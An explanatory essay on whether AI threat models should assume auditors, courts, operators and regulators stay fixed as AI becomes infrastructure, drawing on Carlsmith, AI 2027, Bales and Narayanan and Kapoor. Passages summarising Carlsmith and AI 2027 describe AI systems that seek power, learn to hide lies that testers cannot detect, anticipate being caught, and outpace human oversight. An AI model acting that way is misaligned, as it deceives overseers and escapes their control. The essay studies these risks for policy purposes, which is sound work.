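# How oversight institutions change as AI becomes infrastructure

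## What oversight institutions do, and why it matters whether they are assumed to stay the same

An oversight institution is a body, rule or role that can detect, prevent or penalise harm from a technology. Examples include auditors, regulators, courts, insurers, and the technician who watches a machine and can switch it off. Any forecast of serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) depends on an assumption about these institutions, because the harm occurs only if they fail to stop it. Forecasters often describe AI systems that grow more capable and widespread each year, but assume without saying so that auditors and courts will carry on much as they do today. That assumption may be a fair simplification or a serious mistake. Which it is matters most if hospitals, firms and public offices come to depend on AI, because the institutions would then have to oversee a system that nobody can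 readily turn off.

### An invented case: the hospital schedule

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that decides which patients get treatment, on which day and in which room. The system reads referrals, test results and staff rotas, and rebuilds the timetable every night. A faulty software update then makes it misread a code that a single clinic uses for urgent referrals, so it ranks those patients as routine. The system doesn't crash and the timetable looks normal, but forty people with suspected cancer wait eleven weeks instead of two.

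An auditor is an outsider who checks the system against a standard. Here the auditor might draw a sample of referrals, ask doctors to rank them by urgency without seeing the system's ranking, and compare the two lists. The comparison may reveal the fault as a group of urgent patients scheduled too late. But an audit in March will not catch a fault introduced by an update in April, and a small sample may contain nobody from the clinic in question. The auditor also needs access to the records and no incentive to overlook faults. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a workshop held for the paper thought it obvious that an organisation should not sell services to an AI developer and later audit it.

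A liability rule determines who pays after harm has happened. If a patient whose tumour grew during the delay can sue, and a court can make the hospital or the software maker pay, then both have a reason to test updates before anyone is hurt. The rule therefore prevents harm only indirectly, through what people expect a court to do. For that to work, the patient has to find out that the system caused the delay and be able to prove it. Whoever pays must also have been able to prevent the fault. If the hospital pays but only the software maker can inspect the code, the patient is compensated and the fault remains. An insurer can apply the same pressure earlier by charging more to a hospital that installs untested updates.

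The operator is the person or firm that runs a system in use and is responsible for stepping in when it fails. The hospital is an operator, and so is the manager who looks over the timetable each morning. She is by far the quickest safeguard. If she notices that one clinic's patients have dropped off this week's list, she can put them back before lunch. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "human in the loop" for arrangements in which people review and approve a system's actions before it carries them out. But a manager can approve a timetable without properly checking it. If she has six hundred bookings to clear by eight o'clock, she will approve them whatever they contain. Even with time to spare, she must know what a sensible timetable looks like and have the authority to overrule a bad one.

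These safeguards also depend on one another. The auditor relies on the operator's logs, the patient's lawyer would want the auditor's findings, and the hospital pays for the audit and the manager's time partly because it fears being sued. A change in one safeguard can therefore strengthen or weaken the others.

### Where institutions sit in a threat model

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could lead to a particular serious harm. In the hospital's case, the software maker might ship a faulty update, the system gives urgent patients lower priority, the auditor misses the error, the manager approves the timetable, and patients deteriorate while they wait. Two of those five steps, the auditor's and the manager's, concern people and institutions rather than the software.

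The same holds for threat models of far greater harms. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a sequence in which an AI-related hazard has real effects, the effects spread widely, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and recovery fails. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, so proving that an AI system can do great damage doesn't prove that nobody would manage to stop it.

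Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slower route that involves no disaster. People hand consequential decisions over to AI, lose any meaningful say in them, and eventually lose the means of getting that say back. When the danger is a sudden catastrophe, institutions are a barrier against it, and an author can assume they stay the same while asking what a more capable AI would do to them. On the slower route, the decline of institutions is a large part of the harm, so an author who assumes they stay the same rules the scenario out from the start.

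Risk models usually assume that oversight institutions stay the same. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models are snapshots that follow a likely attack against defenders at an assumed level of readiness, although real defenders adapt and attackers change their tactics in response. They focus mainly on AI-assisted cyberattacks, on biological, chemical and similar weapons, and on some cases of lost control over AI. But a modeller who assumes that hospital audits will keep catching half of all faults is making the same kind of assumption.

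### When a tool becomes infrastructure

Infrastructure is a system that others organise their work around and cannot replace without serious disruption. A large system is not necessarily infrastructure, and the same system can be infrastructure for one person but not for another. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, a study of how scientists took up a new computer system, Star and Ruhleder (1996) ask when something is infrastructure rather than what infrastructure is. A cook relies on the water supply without thinking about it, while a plumber works on the pipes directly. They list several features of infrastructure, including that it sits inside other arrangements, builds on what was there before, and usually goes unnoticed until it breaks.

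Star and Ruhleder's own case shows that people can like a system without depending on it. The Worm Community System was software meant to link about 1,400 biologists who studied a tiny nematode worm. Over about three years, they interviewed and observed more than 100 of these biologists in 25 laboratories. Most said they liked the system, but most had not signed on to it, and some switched to the general internet tools that were spreading at the time. The system became working infrastructure for a few users, but it never became the field's main source of information, which its designers had hoped it would be.

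Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, draws on that study for three tests of when a technology has become infrastructure:

- others organise their work around it;
- access to it conditions who can take part;
- replacing it causes serious disruption.

The wording of these tests is Herrera's, and the 1996 paper has no such short list. In the hospital, porters, pharmacists and anaesthetists organise their work around the AI system once they take their shifts from its timetable. Access to the system conditions participation once a clinic outside it can no longer get its patients a slot. Replacing the system means serious disruption once the staff who used to draw up the timetable by hand have left, because a week without it would mean cancelled treatment.

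The disruption caused by shutting down an AI system affects oversight most directly. An auditor who finds a serious fault in an optional tool can tell the hospital to stop using it, and the hospital can comply that afternoon. If stopping would mean cancelling surgeries, the auditor may only request a repair.

### Wide use is not yet dependence

AI use is widespread and growing. The share of US businesses that reported using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the survey period that ended on 4 October 2026, according to US Census Bureau figures charted by the health-care consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In health care and social assistance, the share rose from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent. Surveys of workers give higher numbers. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a national tracker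 that found 45.2 per cent of employed adults using generative AI for their jobs in May 2026.

None of this measures how much businesses depend on AI. The Census Bureau question quoted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) asked whether the business had used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks. A florist who had a chatbot write one advertisement could answer yes, and so could a hospital that would have to close its operating theatres without its AI scheduling system.

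Figures on how people use AI suggest that the florist is closer to the typical case. The tracker put generative AI use at 6.3 per cent of all working hours. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, reports that 57 per cent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and that 66 per cent of users relied on it only to help with tasks, not to take them over. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in general terms. Most organisations use AI to speed up tasks within workflows they designed before it existed, and people keep the judgement and accountability. If such a tool vanished, the memo would take longer to write, so the tool is not infrastructure by Herrera's tests.

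The working hours may understate how much people depend on AI, however. The hospital's manager might spend ten minutes a day on the timetable, and it would still govern everyone else's day. Averages can also hide the places where dependence comes early. Rothschild and colleagues name software development as a field where people have begun to rebuild the work itself around AI.

They also claim that most firms will confine AI to an assisting role until monitoring, incident response and liability rules have become routine. If they are right, firms would tend not to depend deeply on AI until oversight is in place. That would be reassuring, but the paper is an essay by researchers at Microsoft, which sells AI systems, and it illustrates the claim without testing it. A firm under pressure from competitors might well hand work over to AI before settling the question of liability.

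### What the assumption does to a forecast

An invented example shows how much can depend on whether oversight institutions are assumed to stay the same. Suppose the number of AI systems in use doubles every year and the rate of serious faults per system stays constant. If there are 100 faults in the first year, there will be 200, 400 and 800 in the next three, or 1,500 in all. Oversight catches only some of them in time.

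| Oversight | Share missed each year | Faults that get through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50, 100, 200, 400 | 750 |
| Improves | 50%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% | 50, 100, 100, 100 | 350 |
| Weakens | 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% | 50, 120, 280, 640 | 1,090 |

Although the AI is identical in every row, the largest total is about three times the smallest. A forecaster who predicted the technology correctly could therefore still badly misjudge the harm.

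Yearly harm in the table is the number of faults multiplied by the share that oversight misses. It therefore stays level only if the missed share falls as fast as deployment grows, halving each time deployment doubles. In the improving case, the missed share stays the same from the first year to the second, so harm doubles. After that, the missed share halves every year and harm stays at 100.

To meet this demanding standard, the auditors and operators who caught 50 faults in the first year must catch 700 in the fourth. Slower progress would not be enough. If the missed share fell from 50 to 45, 40 and then 35 per cent, oversight would improve every year, but the yearly number of faults getting through would still rise from 50 to 280. Sienicki and Sienicki express a similar idea as a gap between what AI can do and society's combined capacity to control it, which widens whenever AI's capabilities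 grow faster than that capacity. They add that a widening gap does not prove that control has become inadequate, since there may have been spare capacity to begin with, and that neither side of the gap has an agreed measure.

The phrase "stays the same" is also ambiguous. The row with that label keeps the missed share constant, which requires oversight to catch eight times as many faults in the fourth year as in the first. If the staff and budget stay the same instead, and can catch only 50 faults a year, then 50, 150, 350 and 750 faults get through, or 1,300 in all, which is worse than the row in which oversight weakens. An author who treats institutions as fixed should specify which meaning they intend.

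The way the missed share changes in the example is an assumption. There are four main views on how it would really change as AI spreads. One is that holding institutions fixed is a sound modelling choice if the author is open about it. Another is that institutions will adapt, because people who encounter harm from AI will build better defences against it. A more pessimistic view is that dependence on AI will weaken institutions by eroding the skills and independence people need to object. Finally, some scholars hold that technology and institutions shape each other as they develop, so forecasters cannot predict one first and then work out the other.

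## The case for holding institutions fixed in a threat model

An author can hold oversight institutions fixed without believing that auditors and courts will never change. Defenders of the practice give mostly methodological reasons. They argue that it lets an author study one mechanism of harm at a time, that laws change too slowly to matter much over a short forecast, and that it would be imprudent to count on safeguards nobody has built.

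### Asking what follows if the world stays much as it is

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes two ways to handle uncertainty about the future in a threat model. The author can assess how plausible a claim about the future is, or simply assume that it is true. A threat model that makes such assumptions is conditional, meaning that it estimates how likely catastrophe is if the future unfolds as the author has specified.

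Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, makes his argument conditional on the social and technical setting around AI resembling today's in important respects, even as AI itself becomes far more capable and widespread. Specifically, he assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, and that no AI agent pursues its goal without limit. His only argument for these assumptions is that such a future is plausible enough to prepare for. He compares the exercise to NASA's work on how a space mission might go badly wrong, which doesn't require proof that it will.

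Bales's assumptions fix only the starting conditions. He assumes a world with many centres of power, then asks whether AI might concentrate power in a few hands.

A little probability shows what a conditional model does and doesn't deliver. Write A for the author's assumptions and H for the harm. Then:

P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | not A) × P(not A)

The model estimates only P(H | A), the chance of harm if the assumptions hold. Suppose that chance is 10 per cent, and the assumptions have a 30 per cent chance of holding. Cases where the assumptions hold and harm occurs then contribute 3 percentage points to the overall risk. The model doesn't estimate the chance of harm in the other 70 per cent of cases, so the overall risk could be anything from 3 to 73 per cent.

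Holding institutions fixed lets people argue about one thing at a time. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the claim that advanced AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He argues that the leading defences of this claim don't establish a version strong enough to support fears of an existential catastrophe. Readers can judge whether he is right without predicting a regulator's budget.

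Holding institutions fixed also reduces the number of estimates a threat model needs. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated; a model with ten quantities has forty-five. To add defenders who respond to attacks, modellers would need many more estimates, often without the data to make them. They could instead keep the model static and update it often, though experts at the workshop behind the paper doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

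### Laws change more slowly than the technology

Legislatures usually need years to draft a law, pass it and bring it into force, while AI developers release more capable systems every few months. On this argument, a forecaster looking one or two years ahead can treat the law as fixed. Bengio and colleagues report that in the year before February 2026, AI agents went from reliably completing programming tasks that take a human under ten minutes to completing ones that take about half an hour. Most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to make them legal requirements.

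Even a legislature that can act quickly has a reason to hesitate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data leaves people exposed. Laws that do pass can still leave important details open. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both call on developers of the most advanced AI to assess large-scale risks, but Jackson and colleagues observe that the laws largely leave the methods undefined.

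Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, cites climate change as a sobering precedent. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior government officials began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years later, the problem was still getting worse. Carlsmith concedes that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its source, which would help institutions respond.

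The argument is stronger for short forecasts than for long ones. If a new law takes four years to pass, existing law is effectively fixed in a two-year scenario, but Bales is writing about "the coming decades", in which a legislature could pass several laws. The argument also applies better to statutes than to other safeguards, some of which can change much faster. A company can recall a product within days, and a hospital can change how its manager checks the timetable by the next day.

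Slow legislation is also a reason to assume that institutions' powers and staff will stay fixed, but not that the share of faults they catch will. As in the earlier invented example, the same number of auditors and operators will catch a smaller share as AI spreads.

### Safeguards that nobody has built

People usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. Carlsmith argues that this may not work for AI systems that seek power, because some mistakes grow after they happen. The damage from a bridge collapse stays where it is, but an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory spreads and becomes harder to contain. An AI system that copies itself and gathers resources would resemble the virus. If people might not recover from the first serious failure, it is reckless to rely on a regulator that would be created only afterwards.

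Whether this caution is appropriate depends on what the model is for. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model for setting risk limits may need conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, whereas rougher estimates may be enough for choosing between safety measures. A government deciding whether to permit a dangerous system can reasonably leave a promised audit body out of its model. But if it is deciding whether to fund that body, the model has to include it to estimate how much it would reduce the risk.

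The prudential argument is also too weak to justify holding institutions fixed. It is a reason not to count on better institutions, but not a reason to ignore the possibility of worse ones. If oversight weakens, a model that assumes a constant catch rate will be too optimistic. Bales gives a reason to take decline seriously: frequent AI harms could use up the capacity to deal with further harms, much as Covid at its peaks left British health services with little to spare.

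### What four threat models assume

It is a separate question whether threat models really do hold institutions fixed. Four of them, taken in turn, give a mixed answer.

Carlsmith's argument concerns capable AI agents that make plans and understand their own strategic position. He asks whether developers can stop such agents from seeking power in unintended ways, whether anyone would deploy agents that seek power this way, and whether people could then correct them. Institutions matter to the last two questions. A developer deciding whether to deploy has to consider lawsuits, regulators and reputation. Carlsmith cites the example of Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes had direct costs of about $20 billion. He also notes that drug companies compete fiercely without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because markets, regulation and liability prevent one.

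He expects institutions to change as well. The world in which such agents operate would probably have much better means of detecting and constraining them than the world of 2021, when he was writing. Serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, as nuclear accidents helped to turn the United States away from nuclear power. Carlsmith thinks that such corrections could well be enough to avert catastrophe, but he lists ways in which they might fail:

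- AI might improve too quickly for anyone to learn from early failures.
- Developers who penalise a system for lying might teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect.
- More capable systems would be better at predicting when they would be caught, so warnings might become rarer as the danger grew.
- Less cautious developers might carry on regardless, and put pressure on the others to follow.

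This is an argument that adaptation may fall short, and it would make little sense if he had assumed that institutions stay the same.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. In February 2027 the president decides against nationalising the company but tightens the security terms in its defence contract. After China steals one of OpenBrain's models, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. By August the government is wiretapping OpenBrain employees, and officials have agreed to set up an emergency shutdown system for data centres.

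Safety checks fare worse. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as external release only, so the institute never sees models the company keeps for internal use. Outside evaluators get a public model one week before its release. Their early results suggest it is extremely dangerous, but the company releases it anyway. By September the company's staff can barely follow what its AI systems are doing. The government changes a great deal, but mainly to protect secrets and win a race.

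The scenario then splits into two endings, which differ partly in oversight. In the more hopeful one, outside researchers join the safety work and control of the AI passes to a committee. One author told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the committee includes company heads and the president.

Models of how AI might help attackers come much closer to holding institutions fixed. Jackson and colleagues describe a model of cyberattacks by Barrett and colleagues. It estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each attacks, how likely each step of an attack is to succeed, and how much damage follows. The modellers take a baseline from historical data. Experts, some of them simulated by language models, then use an AI system's scores on hacking tests to estimate how each quantity would change.

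Suppose, in a simplified one-step version of the calculation with invented figures, that 100 attackers make two attempts each per year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attackers to 120, the attempts per attacker to three and the success rate to 10 per cent, the expected damage rises to $36 million. But if defenders respond and bring the success rate back down to 5 per cent, it is $18 million, half of what a modeller who holds the defenders fixed would report.

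An alternative design uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. The network can include defences among the causes, but in its standard form it can't contain loops. This makes it hard to represent institutions that learn, where an attack leads to a better defence and that defence changes the next attack.

Jackson and colleagues themselves want models to take more account of deployment context, the conditions in which people use a system. They regard an AI system's capabilities as a source of risk rather than the risk itself, since harm also depends on human behaviour and the setting. They criticise the companies for tying safety measures to a threshold score on a test. The hospital's scheduling system would get the same score whether or not the manager checked the timetable before approving it.

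Bales's model, by contrast, allows people to keep pace with change by using AI tools and "developing more agile institutions". He then describes how several harms at once could undo this. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state, repeated emergencies could exhaust public services, the wealthy could shield themselves and lose interest in acting, and disinformation could prevent agreement on what is wrong.

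| Threat model | Government | Auditors and evaluators | Operators | Institutions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: AI seeks power | May respond to incidents with laws and treaties | Better detection than in 2021, but AI may deceive the testers | Developers vary in caution; some deploy unsafe systems | Adapt, perhaps too little |
| *AI 2027*: AI takes over AI research | Tightens security and backs the race | See a public model a week before release | Can barely follow the AI by September 2027 | Change quickly, mainly for security |
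| Barrett and colleagues, as described by Jackson and colleagues: AI helps cyberattackers | No separate role | No separate role | Defend at an assumed level of readiness | Fixed |
| Bales: many harms interact | One power among many; may lose capacity | No specific role | Keep up at first; may later lose skills and control | Start much like today's, then weaken |

Only the cyberattack model strictly holds institutions fixed, so the complaint that threat models ignore institutional change is fair to some quantitative models but not to the other three threat models. A better criticism of Bales is that he selects which changes to follow. He acknowledges that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation, which could reduce other harms, but sets this possibility aside because he is interested in how things could go badly wrong. That is legitimate for his purpose, but it means his model can't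 be used to estimate how often institutions would cope.

### When readers take a conditional result for a forecast

The main objection to conditional models is that their conditions get lost after publication. An author writes that catastrophe is likely if institutions stay as they are, but the claim reaches newspapers and ministers without the "if". The usual reply is that this is the reader's fault. Bales states his assumptions at the outset and says that he isn't describing the most probable future. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise warn readers not to confuse scenarios of catastrophe with established forecasts.

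*AI 2027* is a harder case because its stated goal was "predictive accuracy", though it acknowledged that it depicted only one of many possible futures. In November 2025 its authors added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI that matches people across the board, but that their median estimates, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

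*se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people widely took the AI 2027 scenario as a recommendation, and as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. It cites an interview in which Vice President JD Vance said he had read the work. Asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance replied, "I don't know."

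The same team has since written a scenario that takes the opposite approach to institutions. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China agree on a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team hopes a slower timeline will ease several problems, including governments' lack of time to grapple with policy. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario is a recommendation and assumes the government does what the team recommends. Anyone who mistook it for a forecast would be too reassured, so models that let institutions change can also be misread.

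Readers who overlook the assumption that institutions stay fixed are at fault if the author stated it prominently, but not if it is implicit in a success rate taken from past attacks, because they can't discount an assumption they can't see. Even careful readers making a decision need to know how likely the assumption is to hold, and a purely conditional model leaves that out.

Jackson and colleagues suggest remedies that would take an author much less work than a full theory of institutions. One is to record every assumption, with the evidence for it and the author's confidence in it, and to revisit the record when a much more capable AI system appears. Another is to run several models with different assumptions and see where their results differ. An author could run the same threat model with institutions that stay the same, improve or weaken, as in the earlier example of the faulty AI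 systems. If the results barely changed, holding institutions fixed would be a harmless simplification.

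## The case that institutions will adapt

Oversight could keep pace with AI if AI spreads slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, because auditors, regulators and operators would then have time to learn. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They present this view as a description of AI today, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. Events could prove the prediction wrong without refuting the prescription.

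### Why powerful AI might still spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path from laboratory to society into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a usable product. Diffusion is the longer process in which people adopt the product and reorganise their work around it. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not cause sudden change elsewhere.

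They suggest some factors that could slow invention, including researchers' tendency to focus on the same popular ideas, but their argument is meant to hold even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

Innovation is slow when developers can learn only from real use and errors can do serious damage. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced data for better software. But that took more than two decades, because developers couldn't safely make each round of trials much larger than the last. Office work presents a different obstacle, because much of what an organisation knows exists only in its employees' heads. Developers may therefore have to repeat the learning in each sector, or even each firm.

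Diffusion then depends on people changing their habits and organisations changing their structure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity, and to go slowest where the stakes are highest, because people won't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved itself on lesser ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it important work.

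On this view, the hospital in the earlier example would first let its scheduling system suggest a timetable, then let it draft one for approval, and only much later let it move patients by itself. At every step, the auditor would have results to examine and the insurer would have claims to price.

But time doesn't improve oversight unless somebody has a reason to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the pressure to come from the market, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to fill the gaps. They cite self-driving cars, where safer companies have done better commercially. Cruise deployed aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. The more cautious Waymo pulled ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety was a cause of this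 outcome, but the example covers only a handful of companies.

Social media is a counterexample. Companies arguably neglected the safety of the algorithms that choose what users see, and regulators were slow to respond. Investigators can trace a car crash to a manufacturer, but researchers still dispute which social harms the algorithms cause. The hospital's fault seems closer to the social media case, because forty patients wait too long and none of them can see why. The argument that institutions will adapt is therefore much stronger for AI that fails visibly than for AI whose failures look like ordinary bad luck.

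### Resilience as a policy aim

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should aim at resilience, the capacity to deal with harm, by acting in advance to limit the damage. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which uses licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run) to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They think nonproliferation is unenforceable, because the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and costs keep falling, and brittle, because a single leak can defeat it.

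They sort resilience measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government and requiring transparency from developers;
- defences that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
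- measures that help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, such as releasing open models and having several regulators instead of one.

They recommend the last group cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. They are not arguing against regulation. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, observes that their argument doesn't apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

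Their later writing puts more emphasis on the work that adaptation requires. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects nobody foresaw. For instance, most observers did not expect flattering chatbots to harm some people, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. In November 2026 they announced a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. Their launch essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describes institutions as a source of stability that also needs "serious reforms". It criticises people who treat existing organisations and rules as fixed and insist that technology conform to them, and it calls resilience the most neglected defence.

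The leading proponents of adaptation argue that people will have time to reform institutions and should use it. They do not predict that institutions will adapt unaided, so their argument alone doesn't justify forecasting that the share of missed faults will fall.

### Where adaptation acts in the chain of harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes possible reforms in more detail. It distinguishes adaptation, which takes AI capabilities as given and reduces the harm they do, from measures that change which capabilities exist or who can get them. It argues that more adaptation is needed because capabilities get harder to control as costs fall. Training GPT-3, a language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

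They describe a chain of five stages: somebody develops a capability, it becomes available, somebody uses it in a potentially harmful way, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Limits on capability act on the first two stages, and adaptation on the last three. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive emails tailored to particular people. Suppose the criminal uses AI to write to employees of an arms manufacturer, gets into its files and sells them to a foreign state.

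| Kind of adaptation | What it reduces | In the phishing example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Harmful use | Make employees' contact details hard to find; punish offenders |
| Defence | Initial harm once the use occurs | Train staff, flag suspect emails, let few people open sensitive files |
| Remedy | Wider effects once the harm occurs | Keep false documents among the real ones, so the buyer can't rely on them |

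A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why it helps to act at several points. Expected damage is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage per success. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve a different one of these, expected damage falls to an eighth. Attempts could then rise eightfold before expected damage exceeded its original level. In the earlier example of faulty AI systems, the whole reduction had to come from catching more faults. The gain is smaller if attackers adjust, or if one weakness undermines several measures.

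In another of their examples, people gradually hand decisions over to AI, as in the slower route to catastrophe that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. The initial harm is that AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can effectively oversee them. The wider effects range from individual bad decisions to a permanent loss of control.

To avoid harm, a government could forbid automation in certain roles until the system has proved trustworthy, much as drug regulators require trials. Defence could include human approval, audits of provisional decisions before anyone acts on them, and tests that try to fool the auditors. As a remedy, an agency could remove a harmful AI decision-maker from its role. In the hospital, these measures would mean a trial before the system may reschedule cancer patients, a manager who checks the result, and a way to return to manual scheduling and call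 back the forty patients.

In this example, relying on AI could both cause the harm and weaken the defence against it, whereas a phishing email doesn't make the staff's training any worse. Bernardi and colleagues expect that the records of capable AI systems may become too hard for people to check alone, which would push institutions towards AI auditors.

Adaptation also has to be repeated as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues define a society's resilience as its capacity to carry out a cycle of adaptation. The society identifies and assesses risks, works out possible responses, implements some of them, and measures whether they worked, then uses the results in its next assessment. A society therefore becomes more resilient by getting better at any of these steps, for example through incident reporting or staged releases that give people time to prepare.

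Knowing what to do is not enough to solve a problem. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Speed limits and safety campaigns, as well as people taking more care, helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain.

### Rapid adoption and the dispute over diffusion

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion to explain why AI may still be diffusing slowly even though nearly half of employed American adults already use generative AI at work. A company can release a product to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how long they use it and for what. Fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used its models that reason at length before answering on any given day, almost a year after those models were introduced.

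They make the same point about medicine. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors reported using AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. In 2024, about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before.

More recent evidence on ordinary work also supports the view that institutions will adapt. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". Workers use generative AI across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers have adopted it.

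Rapid adoption up to late 2026 is therefore evidence against the claim that people are slow to try AI, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they are slow to depend on it. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's key statement, that nobody had seen rapid adoption in consequential tasks, dates from April 2025, and their figures on doctors are older. National averages can also hide exceptions, and software development may already be one. In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan acknowledged that software engineers and AI researchers had faced the question of how to adapt before anyone else.

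Some critics accept the slow start but deny that it proves much. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. The essay's writer still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, which isn't a direct reply, says they aren't trying to sort technologies into normal and abnormal. They make the causal claim that many of the limits on AI's effects lie outside the technology, in law and organisations, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

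That answer is persuasive only if people keep running those organisations. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything humans can, including managing other AI systems. If it does, a new firm staffed by AI could skip the slow work of retraining and reorganising people. It would still need licences, customers and someone who can be held legally liable, so some limits would remain, but fewer than Narayanan and Kapoor list.

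They concede part of this in a footnote to the guide, where they write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI automates the research that makes AI better (recursive self-improvement). In his 2026 talk, Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now plan regular tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research. In their results as of November 2026, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

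### Attackers do not wait for diffusion

Slow diffusion offers much less protection against deliberate misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) discussed whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he accepts their account of the labour market but thinks that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government intervention, including limits on what companies may release. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they grant that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability.

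Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders can gain the advantage over attackers. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders, who have fuller access to their own systems, made them standard tools. But they also recall that when the internet was new, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

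Slow diffusion helps institutions prepare for accidents but also leaves them exposed to attack, which creates a tension in Kapoor and Narayanan's position. A hospital that wants AI-assisted security has to find the money, choose a supplier and train its staff, which takes as long as adopting new technology usually does. Yet they estimate that freely available models are only months behind the most capable ones. If the hospital needs two years, its attackers could have the better tools for most of that time.

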